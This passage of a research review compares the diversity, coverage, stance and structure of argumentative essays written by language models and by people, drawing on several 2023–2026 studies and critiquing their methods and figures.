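Repeated reasons are also likely to be general, whoever writes them. Two writers who appeal to fairness are much more likely to match than two who want an example of a costly flood, because there are hundreds of floods to choose from. General statements can also fit more than one claim, and models reuse some reasons even in essays on opposite sides. A comparison restricted to repeated reasons could therefore exaggerate how general model writing is. The comparison of unrepeated reasons avoids this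 problem, and the researchers say it showed the same contrast, so it is the best evidence of the three.

### Evidence in other essay studies

Other researchers have compared the evidence or style of human and model essays without matching their main arguments. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 100 people in the United States answered the question "Does money lead to happiness?" Forty-five wrote without a model, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini as much as they liked. The essays of people who relied heavily on the model contained more statistics and expert opinion. People writing alone argued more often from personal experience.

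This complicates the idea that human essays are concrete and model essays are general, since a statistic is usually more specific than a principle. Both findings can still be right, because an essay that appeals to "research" without naming any would count both as using expert evidence and as general. The more reliable difference may be between evidence from a writer's own life and evidence anyone could cite.

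A GPT-4o judge classified the arguments, but the article is inconsistent about which essays they came from. The caption refers to the happiness essays, while the main text refers to model-revised student essays about self-driving cars. The statistical test fits the happiness essays, because Abdulhai and colleagues report the same degrees of freedom for their other comparisons among those essays.

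Personal material is also scarce in older ChatGPT essays. Hyland (2026), in *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*, reviews five studies he did with the linguist Kevin Jiang. They compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 by ChatGPT, on subjects such as boxing and the lottery. The students asked readers more questions and often broke off to make a personal comment, which ChatGPT hardly ever did. *Does ChatGPT Write Like a Student?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025), the study of how writers address their readers, found that ChatGPT relied more on appeals to shared knowledge, which present a point as something the reader already accepts.

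These studies counted features of the language, so they give only indirect evidence about the reasons in the essays. For example, a student can interrupt an essay with an opinion without giving an example. The instructions may also have made the ChatGPT essays more uniform. Hyland says each essay was generated independently, but his sample prompt asks for 16 persuasive essays on transport in a single request.

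*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) describes a collection of arguments broken down into their premises, including unstated ones. Columns from The New York Times averaged 398 words but contained fewer premises than the shorter arguments written by models, mostly from the GPT-5 family. The paper suggests that people include more rhetoric. Some of that apparent rhetoric could be narrative about concrete cases, which takes up space. A paragraph about one flooded street, for example, may support only a single premise.

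It is less clear whether a second model would bring new reasons. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compared essays people wrote with help from GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, both, or neither. A language model extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers used embeddings to measure how similar the points were. Help from one model made people's points more alike, but with help from both, the points were as varied as with no help.

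That is hard to reconcile with the looser results from the newspaper debates, where between 2% and 9% of a model's default reasons had no match in the other four models' essays. A second model would then have little to add. The stricter results fit better, since between 38% and 64% of a model's reasons had no equivalent in the other four models' essays, and a second model could still supply details that the first had left out. The assistance study also differs in important ways. It included creative writing, did not require essays to defend the same claim, and let participants choose what to keep from each model.

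## Which human arguments models reach when asked for variety

A model given only a question tends to give one answer. Kim and colleagues instead asked models for a set of essays that differed as widely as possible, a method called diversity prompting. Some models' sets were at least as varied as the pools of human essays, but a typical set still lacked about half of the main arguments that people had made.

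One pool of essays can be more varied than another yet have lower coverage. Coverage is the share of distinct human arguments on a question that at least one model essay also makes. Suppose four residents each make a different argument about library fines: that fines keep poor readers away, that they teach children to keep promises, that books come back late because the library buys too few copies, and that branch closures matter more. One model writes five essays with five different main arguments, but only the one about poor readers matches a resident's. Its unique rate is 100% and its coverage is 25%. Another model writes two essays about poor readers, two about promises and one about the shortage of copies. Its unique rate is 20%, but its coverage is 75%.

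### A whole set in one request

For each newspaper debate, Kim and colleagues asked each model, in a single call, for as many essays as the debate had human writers. They told the model to think of the range of responses a group of human writers would produce, including sharp disagreement, and to vary the stance, central claim, supporting arguments and organization as much as possible. The model returned the essays as one continuous text with a marker line before each. The researchers chose this format because, in pilot runs with a stricter data format, several models dropped essays or cut them short when asked for more than three.

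The model has its earlier essays as input, so it can avoid arguments it has already used. This means the essays in a set are not independent samples. Six essays from one call are more like a list of six options than like the answers six people would get by asking separately. A second call might produce a different list, and the published figures do not show how much these lists vary.

Asking for everything at once is still a sensible way to get variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with verbalized sampling, in which the model also gives a probability for each response. On a set of simple questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 67% of the answers with a plain request for up to 20, and 56% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. The length of the list made a bigger difference, with the plain request covering 48% when it asked for up to 10 answers and 90% when it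 asked for up to 50. In a typical newspaper debate, each model had only five or six essays in which to match the human arguments.

### How varied the sets were

The table shows the share of main arguments in a set that match no other argument in the same set, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Writers | Unique main arguments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.0% | 40.9–49.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.2% | 48.8–57.4% |
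| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 54.0–63.0% |
| Human writers | 61.9% | 57.5–66.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.6% | 58.0–67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.4% | 79.0–85.7% |

The human figure here is the rate for all writers in a debate, without the cap of five. It is the better baseline for sets with one essay per human writer, although Kim and colleagues use 65.3% in their main discussion. GPT-5.5 repeated arguments clearly more often than the human writers did, while Claude and DeepSeek were close to the human rate. Gemini's sets were much more varied than the human pools, though a Gemini model also labelled the pairs.

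None of these rates can be compared with the models' 3.4% under default prompting, because that figure measures agreement between models. Without a default figure for repetition within one model, it is unclear how much asking for variety helped.

### What the sets covered

One model's set covered between 50% (Claude) and 55% (Gemini) of the distinct human main arguments. Gemini's unique rate was 24 percentage points higher than Claude's, but its coverage was only 5 points higher, so most of its extra variety probably came from arguments that none of the human writers made. GPT-5.5 had the most repetitive sets but covered at least as much as Claude.

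Pooling the essays from all five models, five times as many as there were human writers, raised coverage of the human arguments to 73.9%. If each model had independently covered a random half of those arguments, the five together would have covered about 97% (1 − 0.5^5), so the models largely missed the same ones.

The pooled models covered 98.1% of the arguments that several human writers in a debate had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. They also covered a larger share of the human arguments on questions with two clear sides (79.0%) than on open-ended ones (69.7%). Kim and colleagues read through the results and found that models most reliably reached broad, direct answers to the question. The arguments they missed more often involved a specific example, a narrow proposal or a writer's own way of framing the issue.

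In a debate about whether overcrowded national parks should restrict access, one writer preferred mitigation and more funding to broad restrictions, and all five models made a matching argument. Another writer wanted higher entrance fees to reduce crowding and pay for overdue maintenance, which no model proposed. Models also missed a few arguments that were not rare. Two of the five writers on astrology attributed its appeal to the brain's tendency to look for patterns, but no model did.

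The pooled figure can count an argument as covered even when most models miss it, as the cleanliness debate shows. Under diversity prompting, four of the five models argued for better hand-washing, and four traced the obsession with cleanliness to nineteenth-century conditions and advertising. Only one model matched each of the arguments about cultural differences, suburban mess and religious ritual. The researchers describe these three as missed, but the pooled figure includes them because it requires only one match. Someone using a single model would probably not have seen them.

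Coverage was lower in the longer *Boston Review* replies, at 63.1% for the five models together. In the six most recent forums, from May 2025 to February 2026, it was 53.8%. Kim and colleagues examined these forums because the models may have read older ones during training, and they consider the result consistent with the full collection. The nine-point drop could also mean that having read the older forums helped models recover human arguments, but six forums are too few to tell whether it did. Gemini is also the only model whose training data certainly ended before all six appeared.

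### Arguments that no human writer made

Models also wrote many essays whose main arguments matched no human writer's. In the newspaper debates, 47.6% to 60.3% of a model's main arguments matched a human writer's under diversity prompting, compared with 77% under default prompting. For the *Boston Review* forums, the share was 27.6% with all models pooled. Pooling may lower this share because it counts an argument made by all five models only once, and such arguments are probably the most likely to match a person's.

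In the debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, the models' varied sets stayed close to the default answer. Every set again included the default argument that this influence modernizes services but weakens accountability or regulation. Two models also made the same argument as a human writer who warned that the government was becoming dependent on private contractors and less able to regulate the industry. No model matched the writers who discussed the industry's lack of demographic diversity, its campaign for more visas, or its similarity to other innovative industries.

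All five models produced one argument that no human writer in the debate had made, which was that technology workers moving into government is a necessary corrective that makes public services work better. Two other new arguments each came from a single model. One was that the industry wants to dismantle labour protections and the social safety net to preserve its business models, and the other was that its influence would disadvantage vulnerable people who rely on services staffed by humans.

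Kim and colleagues describe the shared addition as a second convergence, outside the range of the human arguments. The agreement is striking, but the new argument is close to the old one, keeping the gain and leaving out the loss. Models may get some of their variety by splitting one balanced answer into several one-sided ones, which would explain why they arrive at the same additions. Assigning a model a side does not always prevent balanced answers. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), researchers assigned different stances to different models, but responses to sensitive prompts sometimes drifted toward hedged or non-committal positions.

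As under default prompting, a model's argument that matched none from a debate's few human writers was not necessarily new. All five models argued for restricted access and reservations to protect national parks, but none of the four writers in that debate did. All five also argued for sharply cutting corporate funding of research to prevent profit from distorting science, and again none of the four writers did. These are simply the "yes" answers to the two debate questions, and plenty of people surely hold them, so the models were filling gaps in the human pool.

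Other unmatched arguments could be strained or pointless, and counting matches doesn't distinguish these from useful additions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring validity alongside coverage, by checking whether people support a viewpoint or consider it defensible. Kim and colleagues did not check the unmatched arguments this way, but they could ask readers whether each argument is defensible and whether they have heard anyone make it.

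Coverage also depends on who supplies the reference arguments. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training collection with at least five perspectives for each situation. More than 3,000 situations originally had only three or four, so the researchers used a prompt to generate the rest. Matching one of those added perspectives is weak evidence that a model reaches human views. The debate collection avoids this problem because people wrote all of its reference arguments.

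### How much another group of people would cover

Whether covering half of the human arguments is a poor result depends on how many a second group of people would cover. Kim and colleagues had no second panel of writers for each debate, but their published figures allow a rough estimate, which they do not make themselves.

Let s be the share of distinct human arguments that only one writer in a debate made. The pooled coverage of 73.9% is a weighted average of the rates for one-off and repeated arguments:

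0.739 = 0.678s + 0.981(1 − s)

Solving this gives s ≈ 0.80, so about 80% of the distinct human arguments were each made by only one writer in their debate. If an argument counts as covered only when someone other than its author makes it, the other human writers covered about 20%, while one model covered 50–55%.

The same reasoning applies to the models' unmatched arguments. Only about 38% of human main arguments had a counterpart among the other writers in the debate, and a model's argument was more likely than that to match a human writer's. If having no match puts an argument outside the range of what other people said, then most human arguments are outside it too.

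However, 20% is probably too low an estimate for a fresh panel, because an argument had to appear twice in the same group to be counted, while a second panel would need to produce it only once. Two invented cases, each with panels of five writers, show how much this matters.

In the first case, a question has ten possible arguments, and each writer makes one of them, with all ten equally likely. Any one argument has a 41% chance of appearing in a panel of five writers (1 − 0.9^5), so a second panel would cover 41% of the first panel's arguments on average. About 80% of the distinct arguments in a panel would each be made by only one writer, and about 66% of the essays would make an argument that no other essay in the panel makes.

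In the second case, 40% of writers make the same popular argument, and each of the others makes an argument that no one else would think of. About 65% of the essays would again have no match, but a second panel would cover only about 22% of the first panel's distinct arguments. Both cases fit the published human unique rate of 65.3% for samples of up to five. A second human panel might therefore cover roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the first panel's distinct arguments, less than one model covered with the same number of essays.

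Both cases assume that the writers are independent draws from a larger population, and newspaper contributors probably were not. If editors always commissioned one writer for each of the same five positions, no two writers in a panel would agree, but a second panel would cover every argument in the first. The true figure could therefore be well above two-fifths. The calculation also treats debates with different numbers of writers alike. It does mean that 50–55% on its own is not evidence that models cover less than people would, though it does not show that they cover more.

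Two studies set aside a second human sample, and in both the models fell far short of it. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compared people with five small open models on three tasks: finding unusual uses for objects, listing unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human response as covered if the embedding of a response from a model, or from the second human sample, fell within a fixed distance of its own. The second human sample, equal in size to the first, covered about 89% of it on every task. The models averaged 35%, 39% and 47%, and even pooled they covered less than the second human sample did.

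The human figure is so high partly because Yang and colleagues chose a distance within which about half of the human responses had at least 15 human neighbours. A second sample of the same size will nearly always include at least one response in a neighbourhood that crowded. A panel of five essayists is too small to have neighbourhoods like that, so the 89% is not the coverage to expect in a newspaper debate. The models' shortfall is sounder evidence, because it also appeared at shorter and longer distances. It was largest for unusual human responses, much like the gap between common and one-off arguments in the debates.

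On average, between 94% and 98% of the models' responses were close to some human response. This supports the suspicion that many of the models' unmatched debate arguments would match a human argument if the pool of human arguments were larger. The comparison is loose because these models were not asked for variety and the tasks did not call for arguments.

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, used book reviews from Goodreads. For each book, they grouped similar sentences from 1,000 human reviews into topics, then sorted the reviews into five perspectives by the topics they discussed. A separate set of human reviews covered 97.6% of these perspectives, while the models covered 28.5% to 51.6%, depending on the model and settings.

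In one condition, the researchers gave the models a different invented persona for each review. With personas, Google's Gemini 2.5 covered 97.9% of the topics, up from 71.8%, but only 33.8% of the perspectives. Its reviews mentioned nearly every topic people mentioned but missed most of the combinations that distinguish one reader's view from another's. A set of essays could likewise include most of the considerations in a debate but attach them to the same few main arguments.

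These studies used hundreds or thousands of human texts, while the debates had only a handful each. A model asked for variety may cover as much as a second group of five people but much less than a second group of five hundred, because people keep supplying views that the model does not reach. One could partly test this on the larger newspaper debates by splitting the writers in half at random, then comparing how much of one half the other half covers with how much an equal number of model essays covers. This would give people and models the same number of attempts, although the effect of editors choosing complementary writers would remain.

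### When people also try to be varied

Each newspaper contributor defended one position, while the models had to imagine how a whole group would respond. In *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) made a closer comparison by giving people and a model the same task. They asked GPT-4 and paid crowd workers to write short opinions both agreeing and disagreeing with statements about social norms, such as "It's good to be a hard worker", and with claims from an online debating forum.

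The researchers had models name the criteria behind each opinion before explaining it. For an opinion against hard work, the criteria might be burnout and stress. This prompting was meant to produce different values as well as different wording. It helped weaker models more than GPT-4. With a ten-opinion example in the prompt, asking for criteria raised the average distance between the embeddings of the reasons on the forum claims from 0.237 to 0.283 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.370 to 0.378 for GPT-4. Without an example, asking for criteria made GPT-4's reasons less varied.

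Hayati and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4 for more opinions, up to 20 per statement, to see when it ran out of perspectives, and grouped criteria with similar meanings. For the forum claims, the crowd workers' opinions contained an average of 10.6 groups of criteria in favour and 11.0 against, compared with 7.9 and 8.3 for GPT-4. One person usually produced fewer groups than GPT-4, but two or more people together tended to match or exceed it.

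This result is consistent with the idea that a model can be more varied than one person but less varied than a group. However, it is a count of criteria, so it doesn't show how many of the workers' opinions GPT-4 also gave. GPT-4 also extracted the criteria from the human opinions and grouped them, and white people and people with bachelor's degrees were overrepresented among the workers.

*From Arguments to Key Points* (2020) gives some idea of how well people can anticipate others' arguments. It matched short arguments to key points written without reference to them. The key points covered 72.5% of the arguments, and about seven for each side of a topic were enough. This percentage counts every argument, so popular ones have more weight than they do in the coverage of distinct arguments. By the same count, the five pooled models covered the main arguments of about 79% of the human essays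 in the newspaper debates (0.619 × 0.678 + 0.381 × 0.981). The two figures are similar, but a key point can be broader than an essay's main argument, and the models reached 79% only with a full set of essays from each.

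## Conclusions, strength of stance and order of argument

A model asked for varied essays on a yes-or-no question can simply write some for each side. That makes the set more balanced but may add only one argument. A set of essays can vary in the side taken, the strength of the stance or the argument used, and hardly vary in the other two.

Essays can vary widely in their conclusions but little in their arguments, or the reverse, as two invented pools of ten essays about library fines show. In the first, five essays argue for abolishing fines because they drive away poor readers, and five argue for keeping them because they get books returned. All ten take a firm stance. In the second, nine essays argue for abolishing fines, each for a different reason, but six of the nine support only a trial. The tenth argues firmly for keeping fines because they teach children to keep a promise.

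| Pool of ten essays | For and against abolition | Firm essays | Main arguments | Unique rate, sample size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 and 5 | 10 | 2 | 4.0% |
| One-sided | 9 and 1 | 4 | 10 | 100% |

A reader of the balanced pool would learn what each side wants but find only one argument for each. The pool's unique rate is about as low as the 3.4% for the models' representative arguments in the newspaper debates. An even split between sides is therefore not evidence that the arguments are varied.

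### Which side, and how firmly

Kim and colleagues compared stances in the 97 newspaper debates that have two clear sides. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote down the two sides of each debate and gave every essay one of five labels, from strong support to strong opposition. "Support" means answering yes, or choosing the first option if the question offers two. A weak stance takes a side but substantially limits or qualifies it, for example by arguing that fines should be abolished only for children. The neutral label covers essays that never choose a side and essays that reject the question's premise or recast the dispute. An essay arguing that branch closures matter more than fines would therefore get the same label as an undecided one.

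| Final stance | Human essays | Model essays, default prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the proposition | 49.7% | 56.1% |
| Opposes it | 43.1% | 34.5% |
| Neutral | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| Strong, on either side | 76.1% | 63.4% |
| Weak, on either side (by subtraction) | 16.7% | 27.2% |

Models took a strong stance almost 13 percentage points less often than humans. The neutral shares differ by only about two points, so most of that gap comes from essays that choose a side and then qualify it. This fits the hedged supporting reasons in the same collection. Some of these questions probably deserve a qualified answer, so the weaker stance is not necessarily a fault.

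The difference in sides is weaker evidence. The labels cover 8,496 essays, which works out to 531 by people and 2,655 by models under each of the three kinds of prompting. But model essays on the same question tend to agree, so they provide much less information than 2,655 independent answers would. If all the model essays on each question took the same side, there would in effect be only 97 observations, one per question. A share near one half would then have a margin of error of about ten points, so the models' six-point lead in support could be due to chance.

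The shares are also totals over all 97 debates, so they do not show whether models disagree about any single question. Suppose every model essay answered yes in half of the debates and no in the other half. Support would be 50% overall, but no debate would have essays on both sides. The low unique rate does not answer this either, because a question could still have two main arguments, one on each side. The share of debates in which each model wrote on both sides would be more informative.

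Diversity prompting lowered the models' support to 49.6%, almost exactly the human figure, but only 66.4% of their essays took a strong stance, a smaller share than among the human essays. The instructions asked for varied stances, so a model could reasonably follow them by including some hedged essays. The human share of strong stances may also be unusually high, because the newspaper invited its contributors to take part in a debate.

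All of these figures depend on labels assigned by a model, which the researchers checked only lightly. One member of the team labelled 20 randomly chosen essays and agreed with the model on 14 of them (70%, kappa 0.625). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The researchers do not say which labels caused the disagreements. The finding about firmness depends on the distinction between strong and weak stances, on which careful readers could easily differ. The researchers told the labelling model to judge an essay's final commitment and not its tone. But if it still treated opening concessions as qualifications, and model essays concede more often than human essays, it would undercount firm essays by models.

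### The same reason on opposite sides

Two essays can reach opposite conclusions and still share a reason. Someone who wants to abolish library fines and someone who wants to keep them might both point out that most late borrowers forget the date. The first concludes that reminders would be enough, and the second that people need a small penalty to help them remember.

Kim and colleagues measured this kind of reuse in 26 two-sided debates. They started with 250, more than the 97 in the stance comparison, and kept those with at least two firm human essays on each side and at least one firm essay on each side from every model. They used ten model essays from each debate, one per model per side, and four to six human essays.

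The researchers calculated a reuse score for each pair of essays by averaging the share of each essay's reasons that match a reason in the other. If one essay has four reasons, the other has five, and one reason in each matches, the shares are 25% and 20% and the reuse score is 22.5%.

| Pair of essays | Humans, substantial overlap | Models, substantial overlap | Humans, equivalent only | Models, equivalent only |
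|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both support | 40.5% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 18.5% |
| Both oppose | 35.0% | 60.0% | 4.3% | 16.0% |
| Opposite sides | 6.5% | 12.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Model essays on opposite sides of a question shared reasons about twice as often as opposed human essays did, but the overlap was small in both cases. With about 4.5 reasons per essay, two opposed model essays share a little over 0.5 reasons on average, compared with about 0.3 for two opposed human essays. The gap almost disappears when only equivalent reasons are counted.

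Most of the doubling probably reflects the models' general tendency to repeat reasons. The models already reused reasons at 1.6 to 1.7 times the human rate when both essays were on the same side, so the ratio of just under 2 for opposite sides adds little. The larger contrast is between essays that agree, since two model essays on the same side shared well over half of their reasons, even though every essay came from a set meant to be diverse.

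The article is inconsistent about which essays the 12.7% describes. Its summary of the test attributes the figure to default essays, but in the detailed procedure all 260 model essays come from the diversity-prompted sets, and the table of essay pairs labels them the same way. The procedure is more reliable, so the figure describes models that had been asked to vary their supporting arguments. It may understate what separate requests would produce. In a fifth of the opposed pairs, both essays came from the same call, so they were not independent.

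Some of the published matches are convincing. In the debate on pedigree dogs, one essay called breeding to kennel-club standards ethically bankrupt, while another argued for reforming it. Both attributed the dogs' health problems to standards that reward appearance. The match in the debate on doping is more doubtful. One essay argued that drug testing favours rich athletes because they can afford to hide what they take, and the other that legal doping would favour them because they can afford better drugs. Both arguments are about inequality, but they disagree about which policy makes it worse.

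Opponents who agree on some points can still argue well. Two people who accept the same facts about dog breeding can argue about what should follow from them, which is often a better debate than one in which each side uses different facts. However, the second essay then gives the reader less new material.

### The order of the argument

Essays that make different claims may still present their arguments in the same order. To study this, Kim and colleagues had a model label each paragraph with one or more roles: stating the thesis, supporting it, raising an objection, rebutting one, conceding a point, reframing the question, drawing out an implication or making a proposal. A second set of labels recorded whether the paragraph mainly argues, explains, narrates or describes.

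In the newspaper debates, default model essays followed 29.4% of their supporting paragraphs directly with a proposal, compared with 12.3% in human essays. Human essays more often continued with further support (50.5% against 36.0%). The *Boston Review* forums showed the same two differences, with proposals following 17.7% of supporting paragraphs in model essays and 7.2% in human essays.

The researchers also report that model essays more often open with the thesis and end with a proposal. They show this in charts that divide each essay into eight parts, but their text gives no figure for the difference. The sequence of thesis, support and proposal made up 5.8% of three-paragraph runs in the models' newspaper essays and 1.6% in the human ones. In the *Boston Review* it was almost absent from both groups, at 0.1% and 0.2%. People were more likely than models to follow one rebuttal with another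 in the newspaper debates, but less likely to do so in the forums.

Kim and colleagues conclude that models follow a more fixed order, but the transition rates do not establish this. The rates are averages, and two groups can have different averages while their essays vary equally. After a supporting paragraph, people continued with more support about half the time, whereas models split more evenly between support and a proposal. On those figures alone, the next step in a model essay is, if anything, harder to predict. A direct test would compare the whole sequence of paragraph roles in each essay with the sequences in other essays on the same question. It should also account for the number of paragraphs, because the same text will contain more moves from support to support if it is split into ten paragraphs instead of five.

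The labels for paragraph roles are also the least reliable in the study. Two members of the team labelled 83 paragraphs and chose exactly the same roles for 54.2% of them (kappa 0.49). After they settled their disagreements, the labelling model matched the agreed roles for 51.3% (kappa 0.44). This test is strict, since one extra role makes the whole paragraph a mismatch. As with the labels for matching arguments, systematic error is the greater worry. For example, the labelling model might detect a proposal that begins "Cities should" more easily than one implied through a story.

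The labels for how a paragraph is written were more reliable, matching the agreed labels for 91.5% of paragraphs (kappa 0.71). In the newspaper debates, 71.5% of human paragraphs mainly argue, compared with 89.7% of model paragraphs under diversity prompting and 89.1% when models wrote from a person's position. People used more of their paragraphs for explanation and narrative. That nearly nine in ten model paragraphs are of one kind is better evidence of uniformity than the transitions are.

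### When people write with a model

The essays so far came either from people or from models, but many real essays are a mixture. Two studies from March 2026 examine what happens to stance and structure when a model helps with a person's essay.

In the experiment with essays on whether money leads to happiness, Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users of GPT-4o mini were more likely to write a neutral essay. GPT-4o labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. Of the 55 people who could use GPT-4o mini, 28 were light users, who reported that it had written less than 40% of their text, and their chat records confirmed this. Twelve of them refused to use the model for their essay. The other 27 people were heavy users.

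The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 20% of the essays by people writing alone had been neutral, the share among heavy users would be about 34%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017), although elsewhere the article gives the threshold as p < 0.036.

The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the reported test leaves out the light users. The researchers infer that the model-written essays fail to convey what their users really thought. The questionnaire before the task covered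 AI and writing habits, not money, so the researchers have no earlier opinion to compare with each essay. Heavy users did say that their essays were less in their own voice, which gives the inference some support.

A model can change an essay's argument without changing its conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise essays on self-driving cars that 86 students had written in 2021. One student argued that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, returned a version in which the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but America was still not ready. Counting how many essays take each side would not detect this change. The researchers say that such revisions tended to favour self-driving cars, so models do not always make essays more neutral. They base this on examples and do not report how many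 essays changed sides.

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, studied structure on a larger scale, but they simulated the AI help. They took 1,375 student essays on two topics, car-free cities and the American electoral college, and had GPT-5 mini rewrite each one in three ways. One prompt asked for an improved essay, another asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments and rebuttals, and a third let the model rewrite the essay in its own way. No student took part in the rewriting or could reject a change. GPT-5 mini also wrote 1,375 essays from the assignment alone, which brought the collection to 6,875.

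GPT-5 scored every essay from 1 to 5 on several structural features. The variance of the scores for cohesion, meaning how well the parts connect, fell by 68% to 78% after rewriting, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 70% to 78%). With the simplest prompt, the average score rose from 2.09 to 4.07 for the least cohesive third of essays and from 3.49 to 4.12 for the most cohesive third. Much of this convergence comes from improving weak writing.

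The pattern was different for other features. Scores for the number and integration of viewpoints became more spread out under all three prompts, though only slightly under the one that asked for counterarguments. The spread of scores for depth of argument shrank by about half under the two vaguer prompts and grew by 89% under the detailed one. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that convergence depends on how people use a model. Their results support this for these scores, but they tested only one model and two topics.

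But essays with similar scores can still differ. Two essays can both earn a 4 for cohesion and present their points in different orders, and a hundred essays can earn different scores for viewpoints while drawing on the same three. The essays that GPT-5 mini wrote alone show why it is hard to judge variety from scores. Their scores for structural originality hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.11 compared with 0.49 for the students. Yet their average was higher, at 2.01 against 1.51, so GPT-5 rated the students' essays as closer to a standard template. The researchers tested whether GPT-5 gave stable scores when it repeated the task, but they left comparison with human readers for later work.

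## Distance between essays in embedding space

Matching arguments requires a judgement about every pair of essays. With embeddings, software turns each essay into a list of numbers and calculates the distances between them, so a researcher can measure the spread of a thousand essays in minutes. Interpreting those distances is much harder, because an embedding reflects a good deal besides the argument. Two comparisons from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, model essays were 64% less spread out than human essays, and in the other the two groups were almost equally spread out. Differences in which essays each team compared explain most of the apparent conflict.

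### Three essays with two numbers each

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the measures work. This example uses essays 2, 7 and 8 from the invented library pool. Essays 7 and 8 make different arguments about similar subjects (an overdue novel and the waiting list for a bestseller), so we assume the software places them close together.

| Essay | Embedding | Main argument |
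|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 0) | Abolish fines |
| 7 | (0.6, 0.8) | Abolish fines |
| 8 | (0, 1) | Keep small fines with exemptions |

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Identical lists score 1. The calculation multiplies the first numbers together, multiplies the second numbers together, adds the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 1 for all three essays. Essays 7 and 8 therefore have a similarity of 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. Essays 2 and 7 score 0.6, and essays 2 and 8 score 0.

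The cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so the three distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. Their average, 0.53, is the mean pairwise distance of the pool.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into a count. It arranges them in a square table with one row and one column per essay, and divides every entry by the number of essays. The eigenvalues of this table add up to 1 and show how evenly the essays spread over independent directions. The score applies the formula for the effective number of arguments to these eigenvalues instead of to shares. The eigenvalues here are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which gives a score of 1.89. The score for three essays can range from 1, if they are identical, to 3, if they are at right angles to each other.

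The effective number of main arguments in these three essays is also 1.89, since two of them share one argument and the third has another. The match with the embedding score is a coincidence, because the embedding groups essays 7 and 8 by their subject matter, while a reader comparing arguments would group essays 2 and 7.

### What an embedding mixes together

Topic has the largest effect on embedding distance. Schaeffer and colleagues embedded short model responses and found a median similarity of about 0.11 between responses to unrelated requests. Responses to the same request usually scored around 0.7 or higher, even when they expressed different ideas.

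Among essays on one topic, the distance still depends on style and register (how formal the writing is) as well as argument. In *AI in the Gray*, Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues (2023) compared arguments from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, with those from users of the debating website Kialo on about 2,800 debate topics. They measured how much the embeddings varied in random samples of 100 arguments on the same general subject. Human arguments varied more in almost every subject. The researchers cautioned that style could explain some of this gap, because the model repeatedly opened with phrases such as "some people argue that" or with a topic followed by a colon.

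The comparison favoured people in two other ways. The human arguments came from Kialo, where moderators check that a new argument has not already been covered, and the model ran at a temperature of zero, the least varied setting.

Length may also affect the distance between essays. A 500-word essay can cover most of the standard considerations about library fines, while a 250-word essay has to leave some out. Two long essays could therefore mention nearly the same considerations and have similar embeddings, even if each bases its main argument on a different one.

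Schaeffer and colleagues tested how often short responses with similar embeddings make the same point by having a language model label the main idea in each response. Cosine similarity only modestly predicted whether two responses shared an idea. Rewording a request could also increase the spread of the embeddings considerably without a statistically significant increase in the number of ideas.

Nobody seems to have run the same test on essays. Anyone could run it on the material from Kim and colleagues by embedding the essays and checking whether pairs labelled equivalent are closer together than pairs labelled different.

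### The GRE essays of 2023 and 2024

Zhong and colleagues, whose raters scored model essays for the GRE, also measured how similar the essays were. They picked two published GRE questions at random. One was how far the writer agrees that governments should not fund scientific research whose consequences are unclear, and the other was whether one must study a society's major cities to understand its most important characteristics.

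Ten models each wrote 100 essays on each of the two questions, 2,000 in all. The researchers asked for about 500 words and set the temperature to 0.4 for every model except Google's Bard, whose temperature they could not set. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and the small version of Llama 3 date from 2024. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bard, Mistral, Koala, Vicuna and the original Llama date from 2023. The researchers compared these essays with 100 on each question by candidates who took the examination in 2021.

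The researchers compared essays only with others from the same source on the same question, so each group of 100 essays gave 4,950 pairs. For every pair, they calculated one cosine similarity from embeddings and another from counts of three-word sequences. The second was high only if the two essays used the same phrases.

The results appear as charts, without averages. Measured by embeddings, essays from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini were among the most alike, and the human essays were among the least alike. The models' essays scored much lower on shared three-word sequences than on embedding similarity, but generally still higher than the human essays. Any two essays on one question will have fairly similar embeddings and few three-word sequences in common, whoever wrote them, so the gap between the two scores doesn't by itself show that models repeat their ideas in new words. The comparison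 with the human essays is more informative, and most models repeated themselves more than the human writers did on both measures.

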